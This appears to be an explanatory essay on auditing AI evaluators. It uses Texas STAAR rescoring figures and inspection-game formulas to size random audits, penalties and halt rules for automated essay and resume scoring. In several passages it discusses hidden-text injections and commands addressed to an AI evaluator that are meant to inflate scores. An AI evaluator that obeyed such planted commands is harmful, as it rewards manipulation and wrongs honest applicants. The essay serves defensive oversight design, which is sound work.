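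### Appeals correct errors in one direction

Appeals don't catch false passes, because the people who receive them don't complain. In Texas, the schools don't either, since the state grades them from A to F largely on their students' test results. A school district can ask for a person to rescore a written answer, but pays $50 if the score doesn't improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*.

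Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. People had originally given 42% of those scores, although they grade only about a quarter of the answers. One likely reason is that the routing rule sends people the difficult answers.

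Districts request rescores where they expect to benefit. According to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Northside district used a model to identify schools for extra requests, then submitted 60 tests from one of them. Three reached a higher performance level. The North East district submitted none because it concluded rescoring wouldn't improve its scores or ratings. Choosing tests this way is a sensible use of a district's money, but undeserved high scores go unchecked.

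Texas also only raised scores when it reviewed them on its own initiative. In 2026, about 27,200 students got extra credit for brief typed answers, which the scoring program hadn't graded, and nobody lost credit, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). Sparing students a late reduction may be fair, but a process that can only raise scores can't correct a false pass even when someone finds one.

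Appeals are also a poor guide to how often the evaluator errs. Rescoring changed fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the 2026 reading tests, but it changed 24% of the 597 tests submitted by one district, Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City. The first figure understates the error rate because nobody rechecked most of the answers, and the second probably overstates it because the district chose which tests to submit. Even a changed score shows only that two graders disagreed. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes an official opinion that makes this point about the district's rescored tests.

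A random audit avoids the selection problem if the operator draws cases from all submissions, regardless of their verdicts. If the operator draws only from borderline cases or complaints, the audit misses the same cases those routes miss. The operator should draw the cases after submissions close, so that nobody can know in advance whose submission a person will review.

### How much checking deters manipulation?

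Game theorists study this question with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides how often to check. Let $p$ be the share of submissions that people audit and $d$ the chance that a reviewer detects a manipulation in an audited file. A successful manipulation gains the submitter $G$, and a detected one costs a penalty $L$. The chance of detection is $pd$, so manipulation stops paying when

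$$p\,d\,L \ge (1 - p\,d)\,G, \quad \text{or} \quad p\,d \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the penalty is four times the gain, the right-hand side is 1/5. A reviewer who detects half of the manipulations they audit must then audit 40% of submissions.

| Penalty | Audit share needed if reviewers detect 50% | Audit share needed if reviewers detect 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 100% | 56% |
| 4 times the gain | 40% | 22% |
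| 19 times the gain | 10% | 6% |

Better detection therefore saves a lot of reading, but it isn't always possible. If reviewers recognise only 5% of invented jobs, a penalty of four times the gain won't deter applicants from inventing them, even if people read every application.

The operator can also save time by checking mainly the cases that passed, because a failed manipulation gains nothing. An employer who invites 500 of 10,000 applicants can reach an audit share of 40% by reading 200 of the 500. This saves little time on an exam that nearly everyone passes.

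Each submitter gains less from manipulation as more of the others manipulate, as Baxi and colleagues found with résumés. Suppose an employer interviews three of ten equal applicants and manipulation always works. If only one applicant manipulates, their chance of an interview rises from 30% to 100%. If the other nine already manipulate, the tenth raises their chance only from zero to 30%. An operator who wants manipulation to stay rare should therefore audit a large enough share of cases to deter a submitter when hardly anyone else is manipulating.

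An audit that deters all manipulation finds none, so it looks like a waste of money. If the operator then cancels it, manipulation becomes worthwhile again. The operator has to keep auditing even after years of clean results, and submitters have to know about the audits, since an audit they haven't heard of can't deter them.

### Why a heavy penalty can't replace reviewers

Raising the penalty costs less than hiring reviewers, so operators may be tempted to audit very little and punish severely. But reviewers and detectors sometimes accuse honest people. Let $f$ be the chance that an audit wrongly penalises an honest submission. Honest people then also face an expected penalty of $pfL$, and the condition becomes

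$$p\,\big[d\,(G+L) - f\,L\big] \ge G$$

If the penalty is four times the gain, the detection chance is 50% and the false accusation rate $f$ is 10%, the share of cases audited has to rise from 40% to about 48%. False accusations weaken deterrence because staying honest offers less protection from punishment.

Larger penalties can also increase the total harm to honest people, even when fewer of them are punished. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 submitters are honest and that $f$, the share of audited honest submitters who are wrongly punished, is 1%. With an audit share of 40% and a penalty of four times the gain, about 40 honest people are punished, and they lose about 160 times the gain in total. With an audit share of 10% and a penalty of 19 times the gain, only about ten are punished, but their total loss is about 190 times the gain.

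In the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, hidden-text checks were often wrong when only one of the two flagged a file. Files flagged by both checks reliably contained manipulations, but only 60 of the 100 flagged by the formatting check alone did, and 41 of the 85 flagged by the image comparison alone. An employer who banned applicants when only one check flagged their files would punish an innocent person about half the time.

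A person should therefore confirm the manipulation before anyone is punished, and the applicant should have a chance to explain it. Removing the hidden text is a suitable response to a list of keywords that could have come from a template, but it deters nobody because it isn't a penalty. A command addressed to the AI evaluator is better evidence of intent and can justify a penalty.

### How many checks does it take to find a problem?

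If a share $\pi$ of submissions is manipulated and reviewers recognise every case they read, the chance that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-\pi)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to fall to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\pi)}$$

With 1% manipulated, $n$ is 299. Reviewers who recognise only half of the cases need about twice as many checks.

| Share manipulated | Checks needed if reviewers recognise every case | Checks needed if they recognise half |
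|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the pool, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A national exam with a million essays needs no more checks than an employer with 10,000 applications. Deterrence, however, depends on the share of submissions that people read. Auditing 299 of 10,000 applications at random gives each one a 3% chance of review. If reviewers detect half of the manipulations in the applications they read, the penalty would have to be about 66 times the gain to deter anyone.

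A clean audit doesn't prove that manipulation is absent. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one at which $(1-\pi)^n$ equals 5%. Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, that rate is approximately

$$\pi_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This formula gives the 3% limit for the 100 unflagged résumés that Zhang and colleagues read without finding a manipulation. The checks could therefore have missed up to about 1,800 manipulated résumés, more than twice the number found among the 878 flagged ones.

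A somewhat larger sample of about 250 checks without a finding would have shown, with the same confidence, that the two methods together catch at least half of the manipulated files. Showing that they catch 90% would take about 2,300 such checks.

### How Texas combines routing and sampling

The Texas program scores every written answer in English first. People then score at least a quarter of the answers, and their score is final, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The agency's report on the spring 2024 reading tests shows how it selected them from 9.69 million answers:

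| Reason for human scoring | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

Unusual answers include those with many words the program hasn't seen before, and very short essays that still earned points. Having people review these answers gives them a chance to spot some manipulations that earn a confident score. State officials stress that the program isn't generative AI like ChatGPT. It measures features such as grammar, sentence variety and meaning, so padding is a more plausible threat than a hidden command.

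Human scorers don't see the program's score, so their judgement is independent. The random sample also improves the program. During the 2024 tests, the contractor retrained it on answers from that sample and then rescored everything.

However, the random sample leaves out answers that the program automatically scores as zero, including essays of eight words or fewer and those copied mostly from the test materials. Nearly 16% of third-graders' essays received an automatic zero in spring 2024. Leaving these out doesn't help manipulators, who don't want a zero, but a child who wrongly gets one has to rely on someone to request a rescore.

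The agency and its contractor monitor the scores daily. They count a test question as performing poorly if, for example, the program's average score differs from the human average by more than 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). This is a good way to notice a program that has become too generous overall, but it would miss rare manipulation. If the standard deviation were 5 points on the Estonian scale, the limit would be 0.75 points. To raise the average that much, about 12% of essays would have to contain an injection that added 6.43 points. An operator should therefore also count individual essays that the AI scored much higher than a person did.

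Texas added another route in December 2025, when it began automatically rescoring essays on reading tests for students one point away from the next performance level. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (2026) explains that a state law requires such rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, and that the agency chose to start early. A new test will replace STAAR that year and will also have automatic rescoring, according to *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026) from Region 4 ESC, a regional service centre for Texas schools.

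This route helps students just below a boundary, but doesn't check whether those just above it deserve to be there. It covers many tests, because three boundaries separate the four performance levels. In Northside, it affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. It has also changed which rescores districts request. One official told the reporters that the district submitted tests that were two points short because the state already rescored those one point short.

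The agency says scoring every essay by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the extra cost would be about $5 to $6 per student. That is modest for a test that can affect graduation, though Texas would also need four to five times as many human scorers.

### A plan for 10,000 applications

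Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications in one round and the AI evaluator recommends 500 people for interview. Reading all 10,000 applications at five minutes each would take over 800 hours.

Software first runs both hidden-text checks on every file, at a cost of about $135. At the rates in the résumé study, at least one check would flag about 140 files. The software removes any hidden text before the evaluator scores the applications. People then read four groups:

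| Applications | Number | Hours of reading | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for hidden text | 140 | 12 | Separate manipulation from accidents |
| Recommended for interview | 500 | 42 | Catch and deter false passes |
| Just below the cut-off | 200 | 17 | Correct ordinary errors |
| Random sample, each read by two people | 600 | 100 | Measure what everything else misses |

This takes about 170 hours, or a fifth of the time needed to read everything once. Some files will fall into two groups, which saves a little more time.

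People read all 500 recommended applications, so nobody can get an interview through manipulation without passing a human reader. If readers detect half of the manipulations, a penalty equal to the gain is enough to deter applicants, so the employer doesn't need drastic punishments. To catch invented jobs, the employer still has to contact applicants' previous employers before making offers.

The employer draws the random sample from all 10,000 files before looking at any scores. Two people separately read each sampled file, without seeing the AI's verdict, and decide whether they would invite the applicant. The employer sends no invitations or rejections until they have finished, because a rejected applicant may have accepted another job by the time the employer discovers a mistake.

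Two results should halt automation. The first is finding three or more files in the random sample with a manipulation that the software missed and that raised the score. (The employer can check whether it raised the score by removing the manipulation and scoring the file again.) If only 0.1% of all applications contained such a manipulation, the sample would include three or more about 2% of the time, so a false alarm is unlikely. If 1% did, the sample would include three or more 94% of the time. Readers won't recognise them all, but if each of the two readers independently recognises half, they still have an 83% chance of finding at least three at that 1% rate.

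One or two such files aren't enough reason to halt, but the employer should look for the same trick in all 10,000 applications, remove it and score the affected files again.

The other reason to halt is too many false rejections. About 570 of the 600 randomly chosen files will be rejections. If tests before the launch suggested that 1.6% of the evaluator's rejections are wrong, both readers would be expected to want to invite about nine of these applicants. If both want to invite 18 or more, the employer should halt, since chance alone would produce that result less than 1% of the time. The cause may be manipulation by other applicants, a change in the model or a fault in the software that extracts the text.

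An employer that accepts applications all year should check more of them in the first weeks. If it spread the 600 checks evenly, reviewers would read about 12 applications a week and would take about eight weeks, on average, to first see a trick used in 1% of applications.

After a halt, the AI's scores no longer decide who gets an interview. The employer can repair the evaluator, score everything again and audit a new random sample. It can't reuse the old sample, because the repair will have targeted the problems found there. If 600 new checks find no missed manipulation, the upper limit on its rate is about 0.5%, assuming the readers would have recognised it.

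If the repair fails, people have to read the remaining 8,600 or so applications. That takes about 720 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nine people. The employer should arrange for those readers before the round opens, because without them it will be under pressure to ignore a bad audit and send the rejections.
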